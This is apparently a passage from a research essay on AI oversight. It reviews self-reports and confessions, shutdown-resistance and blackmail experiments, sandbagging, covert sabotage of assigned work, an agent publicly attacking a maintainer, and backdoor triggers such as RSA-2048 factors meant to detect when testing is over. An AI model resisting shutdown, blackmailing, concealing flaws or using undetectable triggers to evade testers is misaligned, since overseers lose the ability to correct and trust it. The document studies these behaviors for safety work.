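Training a model to report on itself can also change the behavior being reported. Blandfort and Pawar saw this when they trained models on records of the models' own behavior, and some of the resulting predictions fit the model before training better than the model after it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids the problem by training honest reporting into an adapter that is switched off during ordinary work. Whichever method the overseer uses, they should run the final test on the version that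 users get.

The methods also differ in what the overseer needs to have:

| Method | What the overseer needs | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Ordinary chat access | A description, often generic |
| Reinforcement learning (Shen and colleagues) | The weights, the training data and the type of misbehavior | A trigger |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | The weights, and hundreds of copies of the same base model with known behaviors, needed only once | A behavior |
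| Adapter for one model (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | The weights and the fine-tuning data | A behavior, sometimes with an invented trigger |
| Confession training (OpenAI) | The ability to train the model, and a judge | Faults in a particular answer |

Outside researchers usually have only chat access, so most of these methods are available only to developers and people working with open-weight models. But if one of these methods finds a trigger that works, outsiders can test it through the ordinary product.

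### What the system leaves out

Suppose the assistant reports that it hides mistakes when threatened, and includes an input that triggers this behavior. The overseer confirms the flaw and repairs it. The assistant might also have an unreported habit of weakening the safety checks in code used to train its successor. Everything in its report would still be true, and no test of the reported trigger would reveal the second flaw.

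Even if an AI system gives good evidence for every flaw it reports, it may have left others out. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model's list of its flaws is complete, because that is a claim about its behavior on every input. Honest reports could even make matters worse if they lead the overseer to stop looking for other flaws. A manipulative system could exploit this by confessing to flaws that are easy to demonstrate and that it loses little by revealing.

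An AI system can omit a flaw from its report unintentionally. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a model trained to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. The model had 52 known behaviors that served this aim. With the adapter, its answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of these behaviors, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the aim. An overseer could have confirmed and corrected each of the 16 without learning why the model had them.

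Confessions can also leave out the most important part. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that confession training seemed to make the results on this test worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. They also warn that a model might confess honestly when asked about a particular fault but not volunteer others.

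Sometimes the reward encourages a model to leave a flaw out of its report. Suppose a judge would notice subtle tampering in 1 of 500 cases, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it and mark the confession down in 1 of 30. If the two penalties are equal, a model that maximizes its reward will confess to some minor slips and omit the tampering. The developer could penalize omissions more heavily, but that penalty would have to be about 17 times as large as the one for a misunderstood confession (500 divided by 30) before confessing earned more reward on average. No penalty would be large enough if the judge would never notice the tampering.

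One remedy is to measure how much a reporter leaves out, using model organisms with known flaws. As a rough illustration, the reports from the model with 52 behaviors covered 16 of them, or 31%. If the same method yielded four confirmed flaws in the coding assistant, and covered the same share of its flaws, the assistant would have about 13 in all and nine would be unreported. The overseer wouldn't know what the nine were, but would know that most of the flaws were still to be found.

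This estimate assumes that the assistant's flaws are as easy to report as the implanted ones. The earlier adapter, which scored perfectly on French phrases and zero on switching to French, shows how badly that assumption can fail. Being unable to report a flaw also differs from being unwilling to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the things they were supposed to be hiding. If an organism denies its flaw because it doesn't know about it, the test shows little about a system that knows about its flaw and conceals it. A capable system might also recognize the implanted flaw as a test, report it to earn trust, and still conceal its own flaws.

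The overseer can also compare the assistant's reports with an independent search. Suppose an auditing agent that hasn't seen the reports finds ten real flaws in the assistant, and the assistant had already reported seven of them. This suggests that the assistant reports about 70% of the flaws that such an agent can find. The comparison uses the assistant's own flaws, so the estimate doesn't depend on how closely implanted flaws resemble real ones. But it doesn't cover flaws that both the assistant and the agent miss, and those may be the hardest to trigger.

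Asking the assistant whether it has left anything out, and running a lie detector on its answer, is less promising at present. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors that read a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its words. When a prompt had told the models to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was 81% to 85%. For models trained to conceal something, it fell to 50% to 65%, and guessing would score 50%. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

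An incomplete report can still be useful. If the assistant reports three real flaws and conceals a fourth, the overseer can still repair the three, but shouldn't take the assistant's silence about other flaws as evidence that it has none. A reporter's track record may also help in judging claims that nobody can test, but omissions are a more serious problem there.

### What the overseer still has to judge

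If an AI system supplies a witness, an input that triggers its flaw, the overseer doesn't have to search for one but still has to work out whether the output is flawed. Suppose an assistant reports that a certain request makes it write encryption code with a subtle weakness, and includes the request. An overseer who knows no cryptography can submit the request and get working code, but can't tell whether the code has the weakness. The assistant could help by adding a program that breaks the encryption. The overseer would then have to check that the program exploits the weakness and doesn't simply contain the secret key.

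Automated judges also need to be checked. Kutsyk and Zieliński used one to classify 500 answers in which a model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions described itself. The judge counted 420 of them as reports of a general tendency to say false things. Independent raters who checked a sample of its labels agreed with only about 30% of those it had classed as general. An overseer who relied on the judge alone would have greatly overestimated how much the reports revealed.

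The overseer also has to decide which reports matter most. An assistant that sends 200 true reports about its formatting and one about sabotage has disclosed the sabotage, but a small team may not reach that report for weeks. Asking the assistant to rank its reports by severity would help only if the ranking is honest, so the overseer should test some reports from the bottom of the list as well as the top.

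## Whether reproduced behavior shows a flaw in values

Suppose the overseer repeats the test and, as reported, the coding assistant hides mistakes in 31 of 100 runs with the threat and 2 of 100 without it. This could support three conclusions. The assistant *can* hide its mistakes, it *tends* to hide them when someone threatens it, or its *values* lead it to hide them, perhaps because it gives more weight to avoiding replacement than to honesty.

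One genuine transcript is usually enough to show that a system can do something, as long as the system did the work itself. In a well-known episode from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to the worker to get past a CAPTCHA. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing because the model couldn't. The episode shows that GPT-4 could write the lie, but not that it could have planned and carried out the scheme alone.

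The overseer needs both rates to support the claim about a tendency, and has them for the attached tasks. But if the assistant had been instructed to hide failures, the same counts would show little more than that it follows instructions. Summerfield and colleagues make this objection to a study of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) in which the researchers had trained or instructed the models to underperform.

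Even a well-measured tendency can have several causes. The assistant may have a *value flaw*, a standing preference for the wrong outcome that would guide it in many situations. It may have misread the line about replacement as a demand for a summary that mentions no errors. Or it may be role-playing, treating the line as the start of a story about a desperate machine and writing what such a machine would do. Rewording the instructions may be enough to fix a misunderstanding, but if the cause is a value flaw, the overseer should expect dishonesty wherever it would help the assistant avoid replacement, including in work unrelated to code.

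### The shutdown experiments

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The researchers gave models a set of simple math problems and, partway through, a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

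Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested this explanation in a similar setup. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep running a command called next_task and to submit all its answers at the end. On its third use, the command also announced that the next use would shut down the machine. They ran each version 1,000 times:

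| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Google DeepMind's 7% includes only runs in which the model ran the command immediately. In the other 93%, the model often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script, so those runs weren't necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as noncompliance, which helps explain why Gemini complied in every Palisade run that included the instruction to allow shutdown.

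The clarified instruction gave shutdown priority. It also told the model to keep running next_task, because in some earlier runs the model had stopped issuing commands, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model how to comply.

The versions that threatened replacement or delayed the shutdown are better evidence against a strong survival drive, since a model with such a drive should have resisted in both. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. Google DeepMind concludes that unclear priorities caused the resistance, but allows that the models might have a mild preference for survival that this setup is too noisy to measure.

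### Palisade's reply

Palisade had already tested clearer instructions and found that they didn't always work. When told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives figures from Palisade's later study of thirteen models, three of which (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

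Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than DeepMind's wording. Instructions that seem equally clear to a person can evidently affect a model very differently, so it is risky to draw conclusions about its values from how it responds to a single wording.

Palisade's researchers also reply that they never claimed the models have an overall drive to survive. They and a member of the Google DeepMind team agree that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. A test by a reader of Palisade's post supports this. The reader's prompt described the session as a graded exercise in which the model earns points for solving problems until a shutdown notice arrives, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. o3 did not avoid shutdown in any of 100 runs, although the reader had tuned the prompt on other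 models.

The main evidence for a survival drive is that resistance rose substantially in every model tested when Palisade warned the model that this was its only copy and that it would "never run again". But Palisade considers the warning unrealistic and thinks the models probably recognized it as fiction. When the reader added a similar line to the graded exercise, no model avoided shutdown in more than 2 of 100 runs. If these models have a survival drive, a clear statement of priorities nearly always overrides it.

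The remaining disagreement is about whether this is reassuring. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argues that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, and that a model that avoids it to finish math problems is already reasoning in the way people worry about. An instruction can block this action, but nobody can list every harmful action that might help with a goal. A member of the team replies that a goal the user supplies is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task, because the user can also supply limits. Both positions fit all the results. To decide between them, researchers would need to know whether one general limit works across many situations its author didn't foresee.

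The experiments therefore support the claims about ability and, for some models with unclear priorities, tendency, but they give little support to the claim that the models value survival for its own sake. Putting the task ahead of an instruction to allow shutdown could still be a flaw. Another commenter compares it to a student hiding their pen during a quiz after agreeing to give it up if someone came for it. A Google DeepMind researcher thinks an escape room is a better comparison, because a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is getting around this.

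### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models in a more elaborate story. Each model managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning. The researchers varied the two motives separately, and these are some of the blackmail rates over 100 runs:

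| Model | Threat and conflicting goal | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cause seems to differ between models. Claude Opus 4 had an 86% blackmail rate in runs where it had no assigned goal and the emails described its replacement as having the same priorities, so a conflict with an assigned goal can't explain that result. For GPT-4.1, the threat of replacement alone had no visible effect. In the main version, an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%, so the lack of such a rule explains only part of its behavior.

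These rates don't show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers repeatedly revised the story to make two Claude models misbehave, and they closed off the alternatives by making the board unreachable and implying that others had already failed to persuade the executive. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay written in response, defends such scenarios as a way to learn which conditions produce which behavior. It also proposes measuring how long people need to elicit the behavior, which would give some idea of how likely it is outside the test. But the essay exaggerates how consistent the result was, stating that every model blackmailed in more than 80% of runs.

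Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use when it published the study. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) cites a later incident that comes close. A volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later looked for the cause in their own models. They conclude that the safety training of the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. They think the model in the blackmail scenario treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AI systems. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when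 it had another name, though the rate was still quite high. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

This is evidence for role-play, but role-play doesn't make the behavior harmless. An agent with a real email account can send a real threat while continuing what it treats as a story. The role-play explanation is useful mainly because it suggests a way to fix the behavior, and because it suggests that the agent may behave better when a situation doesn't resemble fiction.

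### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warn that research on *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, is repeating mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers thought they were teaching apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. But nobody had checked how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

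The paper criticizes scheming research on four grounds: many claims rest on anecdotes, many studies lack a hypothesis or a control condition, the theory is often too vague to establish what would count as evidence, and researchers describe results in terms such as "pretending" that the results don't justify. It also suggests a way to test whether a menacing story adds anything. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A and then learns that dessert B is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them, but a model told both to finish a task and to shut down may be wavering in the same way.

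The dessert comparison is persuasive for the shutdown experiments, where clear priorities nearly eliminated the resistance. It works less well for the blackmail study, which had a control condition and found high rates of blackmail in some models with no assigned goal. Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, whose behavior on stage reveals little about how they would behave elsewhere. That is a good reason not to infer values from one performance, but an AI agent may have the same email access when it is acting out a story as when it is doing real work.

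Another answer is that a single example is enough when the concern is the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and one call can't show which. They accept that ability alone creates some risk, but consider the risk to be of a different order if the system does what people tell it to do. They also accept that waiting for every possible control could delay results until they are no longer useful, because models change every few months.

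Perhaps the best answer came from the same institute. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) registered their research questions in advance and ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features independently. Six, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goals and the staff's, were *strategic*, meaning they changed what the model could gain by misbehaving. The other six included the date and instructions to consult people.

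They modeled the probability of misbehavior as

*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*b* + *c*₁ + ... + *c*₁₂)),

where *b* is a starting level for each model and setting, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. Adding *c* multiplies the odds of misbehavior by e^*c*. This makes changes comparable at different starting rates, since doubling the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 33% to 50%. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 2% to 3%. In the coding assistant's case, going from 2% to 31% multiplies the odds by 22.

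Strategic and nonstrategic features explained about equal shares of the changes in behavior. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* interprets this as support for the view that earlier examples partly reflected genuine misalignment. But the even split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose, and a response to incentives can have more than one cause. For example, a conflict of goals might give the model a reason to suppress the message, or it might just make the model notice that it could.

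### Changing one thing at a time

The overseer can use the same approach to find out why the coding assistant hides its mistakes. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change to the test | Value flaw | Misunderstanding | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the threat but keep its meaning | Little change | Rate may change a lot | Little change if the scene stays dramatic |
| Remove the threat | Rate falls | Rate falls if the threat caused the confusion | Rate falls if the threat made the scene dramatic |
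| State that reporting failures comes first | Rate falls only if the assistant gives instructions more weight | Behavior disappears | Behavior may continue if it suits the character |
| Make the work look real and ordinary | Rate stays the same or rises | Little change | Rate falls |
| Offer a different dishonest way to avoid replacement | Behavior appears | No dishonesty if the instructions are clear | No dishonesty if the setting is ordinary |

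Removing the threat, the obvious control, may not distinguish the three explanations, because all of them are compatible with a lower rate of the behavior. Clarifying the instructions is more informative if the behavior continues, because misunderstanding is then a less likely explanation. If the behavior stops, the assistant may have misunderstood, or it may have a weak value flaw that a clear instruction overrides. The overseer therefore needs to test several of these changes, preferably in combination.

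It can be hard to change only one thing about a test. Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* examines a test in which a document told models that they wouldn't be deployed if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs, and its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. After changes meant to clarify the user's intent, the figure fell to 4.2%, and for o3 it fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya attribute the original behavior to confusion. But one set of changes also moved the rule about deployment to the end of a longer document, with a note that models wouldn't see it during evaluation. The models may have both understood the task better and paid less attention to the incentive.

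A model's stated reasons can suggest explanations to test, but they can't show which is right. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its largest client used the product to monitor ethnic minorities, and the model added a warning about this in 65% of runs. It gave many reasons at once, including the law and the investors' interests. Removing the ethical material reduced the rate to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together.

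More surprisingly, the model's behavior depended on the recipient. It included the warning in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. A model acting only on ethical concern would probably warn the regulator more often.

Controls can also mislead if the overseer kept revising the scenario, always with the threat included, until the assistant hid a mistake. Removing the threat will then probably lower the rate of hiding mistakes even if the threat has no special effect, much as a trigger picked from thousands of candidates looks weaker when retested. Järviniemi and colleagues call this *circular analysis*. To reduce the problem, they tested each revision on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

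The most demanding check is to write down a prediction of what the assistant will do in a new scenario before running the scenario. If the assistant hides mistakes to avoid replacement, it should also be more likely to suppress an email recommending its replacement, even in work that involves no code and no mistakes. The overseer should state how large an increase would count as a successful prediction.

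Checking a repair also requires new scenarios, because two repairs can do equally well on the original tests but differ on others. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations like those in the tests, which reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But training on situations so close to the tests didn't improve results on a broader set of audits. A dataset in which the assistant instead advises users about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well on the original tests and better on the broader ones.

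### When a model recognizes a test

A model that believes it is being tested may act more carefully, which can hide a flaw, or it may misbehave because it thinks that is the expected answer, which can look like a flaw. Anthropic found signs of the first effect when it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting. Across 500 runs, the model blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was an evaluation.

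The shutdown experiments suggest the opposite effect. In 89% of the runs where Gemini was warned of the shutdown and still didn't comply, it expressed uncertainty about whether the message was part of the real challenge. Neither result shows that the belief caused the behavior, because the 89% covers only noncompliant runs and Anthropic's researchers didn't choose which runs the model would call real. The overseer can learn more by changing the cues about whether the situation is real and comparing how often the behavior occurs.

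Aditya and Gerson also distinguish between a model that notices that the setting is artificial and one that works out what the test measures. Only the second can adjust its behavior to get a good result. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the investor email might be a test, but it behaved almost the same way in those runs as in the others.

Lynch and colleagues faced this problem in Anthropic's summer 2026 assessment. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment at a fictional AI lab, but the staff decide to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. It mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 runs, more than any other model. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is far too small to show that suspecting a test caused the covert interference. The researchers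 had developed the scenario partly on this model, so they caution against using the rates to rank models.

### Agreeing on the behavior but not on the rule

People can also agree about what a system did, and even why, but disagree about whether it was wrong. In the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven, but both told the staff what they had done. Someone who thinks an agent should only refuse or object will count these runs as failures, while someone who thinks it may openly pause work it considers harmful might accept some of them.

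In another scenario from the assessment, a founder is hiding a payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped conceal the payment. In another, it discovered the deception and warned the investors, after the founder had told it to stop taking actions. Lynch and colleagues treat both as failures. Many people would welcome the warning, but a company might reasonably refuse to use an assistant that decides on its own to send the company's private information to outsiders.

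Thorstad similarly argues that resisting shutdown may be acceptable in some tasks, and that the experiments on math problems involved no significant harm whether or not the model resisted. Their relevance to a catastrophe depends on whether a model would still resist when the stakes were high and the request was clear.

These disagreements concern what users and developers can rightly expect, so more runs can't settle them. A published rule helps resolve them. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids secretly sabotaging assigned work, so covert interference by Claude would clearly break it. Google has published no comparable document for Gemini, and Lynch and colleagues had to use Anthropic's rules as a reference point when judging Gemini's behavior. An overseer without a published rule can still report covert and open interference separately, so that readers who apply different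 rules can use the same counts.

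## Triggers that exist but cannot be produced

An overseer can stage a threat of replacement, even if the scene sometimes looks fake, but nobody can produce a trigger that contains information nobody has. Paul Christiano illustrated this with a thought experiment that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) treats as a hard case for testers. In it, a model behaves badly only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored.

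A coding assistant like this would report every failed test until the two primes turned up in a project's files, and would then sabotage the project. The trigger exists, because mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. The assistant could recognize the primes with one multiplication in the terminal it already uses. But even testers who understood the assistant perfectly, and so knew what would trigger the sabotage, couldn't test for it without factoring RSA-2048.

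Hubinger is worried about a model that tries to look well behaved during training and testing but wants to do something else afterward. Such a model needs a sign that testing is over. A factorization of a very large number is a good sign because testers can't fake it, and someone will probably publish the real one eventually. A witness usually helps the overseer, but here it helps the model, which can easily check a factorization that the overseer would struggle to find.

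Testers are also very unlikely to produce such a trigger by luck. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, suggests viewing a team of testers as a process that produces inputs and may have a small chance of success even if it usually fails. But a process that guessed primes of the right size at random would find a factor of RSA-2048 only about once in 10^305 tries.

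### How far away the factors are

Whether a tester can produce a factorization depends on the date. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors of that number, which nobody had factored before September 19, 2026. If those factors had been a model's trigger, no tester could have triggered the model at the start of that month, but by the end of it anyone could have copied the factors from a web page.

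This gave testers no head start, because the page where they got the trigger was public, and a deployed model could come across it the same day. An overseer would therefore want anyone who factors such a number to share the factors with testers before publishing them.

*Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring RSA-896 takes about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), and that RSA-1024 would take about 30 times as much, or 900 GPU-years. At the cost per processor-day of Lu's RSA-260 computation, factoring RSA-1024 would cost roughly $28 million, so a large AI company could afford to produce this trigger if it had a good enough reason. RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years, which is a million years on a million processors.

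These estimates extrapolate from a formula for the running time of the best known algorithm and ignore practical bottlenecks such as memory. They also assume that nobody finds a better algorithm or builds a large quantum computer. In November 2026, online rumors of AI breakthroughs in code-breaking led cryptographers to form a group to assess such claims. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

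### Which triggers a tester can imitate

A model looking for signs that testing is over has easier options than a factorization. These four are in order of how hard they are to imitate:

| Trigger | What a tester can do |
|---|---|
| The date is in 2030 | Type the date into the instructions |
| A consistent picture of events since testing | Invent news, prices and software versions that fit together |
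| The factors of RSA-2048 | Nothing at present, although the factors exist |
| A text whose SHA-512 value is all zeros | Nothing, and nobody has proved that such a text exists |

Typing a false date works only if the assistant accepts it. An assistant that checks the date against file timestamps or library versions might force the tester to fake everything else it could check, including events after its training data ends. The assistant can't compare those events with its memory, but it can check whether the details agree with one another and, if it has web access, look for the events elsewhere. More work by the tester makes the imitation more convincing, unlike with the factorization, where a number that is nearly a factor is no more convincing than a random one.

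Hubinger's own example of a condition with no known instance was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In 2019 a tester couldn't produce such a proof or even show that one existed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs accepted it. A tester can give an assistant the files and a checker, so this trigger is now easier to produce than the factors of RSA-2048.

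The example could instead use SHA-512, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits. There are so many more texts than strings that some text almost certainly gives all zeros, but nobody has proved that such a text exists, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

Whether a tester can produce the trigger depends on what the assistant actually checks. If it only looks for a news story that someone has factored RSA-2048, the tester can forge the story. A report that names a factorization as the trigger should therefore explain whether the assistant multiplies the claimed factors to check them. An assistant that can't multiply numbers of this size, and has no tool to do it, can't tell real factors from false ones.

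### Describing the input

Christiano's solution is to relax *adversarial training*. In the standard version, developers use a second AI system, the adversary, to find inputs on which a model misbehaves, and they penalize the model for its behavior on those inputs. In the relaxed version, the adversary may describe an input without producing it. The description is called a *pseudo-input*. An example is "a coding task whose files contain the factors of RSA-2048", which describes a task that nobody can write.

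The method is meant to prevent *unacceptable* behavior, which is narrower than poor performance. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. It is acceptable for the coding assistant to fail to fix a bug, as long as it doesn't hide the failure. Christiano hopes that this rule won't make training much harder, and that a model that always follows it and does well on average will be good enough.

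He sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs:

- A model must still find it easy enough never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
- The adversary must find it easy to come up with one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist.

Allowing more descriptions helps with the second requirement but can make the first impossible to meet. If the adversary may write "a task on which the assistant hides its mistake", every assistant fails, however honest, because a task fits that description only if the assistant hides its mistake on it. But an adversary limited to a list of a thousand keywords may be unable to describe the real trigger. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" and rule out descriptions that include the misbehavior.

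### Hubinger's formula

In the simplest version, the overseer is an *amplified* model, for example a person who can consult the model *M*. The overseer proposes a pseudo-input on which *M* is likely to misbehave, then judges whether it would. The penalty is 1 if *M* would misbehave and 0 if it would not. This scheme treats an absurd situation the same as a common one, and it relies on a rule to exclude circular descriptions. Hubinger replaces it with a penalty based on probabilities.

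Let *x* be a random input from the model's use after release, α the event that *x* fits the adversary's description, and *C* the event that the model behaves unacceptably on *x*. Whether or not *x* fits the description, the model may misbehave, so

P(*C*) = P(α) × P(*C* | α) + P(not α) × P(*C* | not α).

The last term can't be negative. Dropping it gives

P(α) × P(*C* | α) ≤ P(*C*).

Every description therefore gives a lower limit on how often the model misbehaves. Hubinger's approximation uses the description with the highest limit:

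P(*C*) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(*C* | α).

The two sides are equal if the best description covers every input on which the model misbehaves. (Hubinger's note asks for more, that the description fit those inputs and no others, but this isn't necessary. "Any input at all" also gives equality, though it leaves the overseer with the original question.)

The circular description no longer causes a problem. The probability of misbehavior is 1 on a task where the assistant hides its mistake, but an honest assistant's probability of getting such a task is close to zero, so the product of the two probabilities is also close to zero.

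At the rates assumed earlier, the product for threats of replacement is about 3 in 100,000. If the factors of RSA-2048 appear in one task in a billion, and the assistant always misbehaves when it sees them, the product is 1 in a billion, so the formula gives more weight to threats of replacement.

The ranking can change if the overseer looks at a whole deployment, as Hubinger also does. If the factors have a 2% chance of reaching the assistant at some point while it is in use, it also has a 2% chance of misbehaving because of them. A few hidden mistakes are almost certain over the same period, but sabotage of a major project could do far more damage than all of them together. Hubinger notes that using expected harm instead of a probability could account for such differences.

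### What the overseer has to judge

Nobody can measure these probabilities for the RSA-2048 trigger, so the training penalty uses the amplified model's estimates of them:

penalty = P_M(α) × P_M(*C* | α).

Here P_M(*C* | α) is the amplified model's estimate of the probability of *C* given α. Hubinger points out that probability is not well defined for purely logical statements, and suggests asking for a price instead, which makes the question precise but provides no evidence for the answer. For example, a ticket could pay $1 if the factors appear and the assistant misbehaves, pay nothing if they appear and it behaves well, and refund its price if they never appear. A buyer who expects to break even at 30 cents thinks there is a 30% chance of misbehavior if the factors appear.

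To forecast P(α), the overseer can draw on factoring records and progress in quantum computing. P(*C* | α) is harder to estimate, because the overseer has to judge what the assistant would do on an input that nobody can give it. An honest assistant and one waiting for the factors may produce the same transcripts in every test.

Hubinger gives some reasons for hope. The overseer doesn't have to predict everything the model would write, only whether the output would be unacceptable. Conditions that the model can't detect shouldn't change its behavior, so the overseer can ignore them. And the amplified model can query the original, so it should be able to detect every condition that the original can.

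The last reason is weaker if the model doesn't know what would trigger it. Hubinger describes a model that isn't deceptive now but would become deceptive with more information or more time to think. The adversary has to think of that situation in advance, while the model only has to respond when it comes.

An overseer can reduce the risk of approving a bad model by remaining uncertain about any model whose workings they can't see, but they might then never approve a good one. Hubinger therefore thinks it is most critical that some good model is competitive with others, not too hard to find, and transparent enough for the overseer to verify. The amplified model may also share the original's flaw, since it is built from the original. One remedy is to check each new version with an older one that the overseer already trusts.

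An overseer who can't confirm the report may still be able to act on it. A filter can recognize the factors with the same easy check the assistant would use, by testing whether any long number in a project's files divides RSA-2048. It can hold back the first project that contains such a number, and the overseer can then run a copy of the assistant on that project in isolation, which was impossible without the factors. The overseer loses little by running the filter even if the report is false. But the filter would miss factors that someone had encoded or split between files, and it is no use if the assistant's trigger is really the solution to a different puzzle.

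### Evidence from inside the model

A flaw like this would be easy to prove in ordinary software. If a program contains a line that compares a product with RSA-2048 and then deletes the tests, an auditor can cite that line as proof without running the program. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way, but an overseer who has the weights can look for weaker evidence.

One approach is to skip the check by changing the network's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a text and that the next layer uses. If some pattern of activations represents "the factors are here", the overseer could create that pattern directly, without the factors, and see what the assistant does.

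*Latent adversarial training* works along these lines. A search program looks for limited changes to the activations that make the model misbehave, and developers then train the model to behave well despite them. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues used the method on image and language models to remove implanted triggers without knowing what the triggers were, and to defend against kinds of attack that the training hadn't included. Later that year, a team including Abhay Sheshadri and Aidan Ewart directed the search at particular kinds of misbehavior and found that this removed implanted triggers more effectively.

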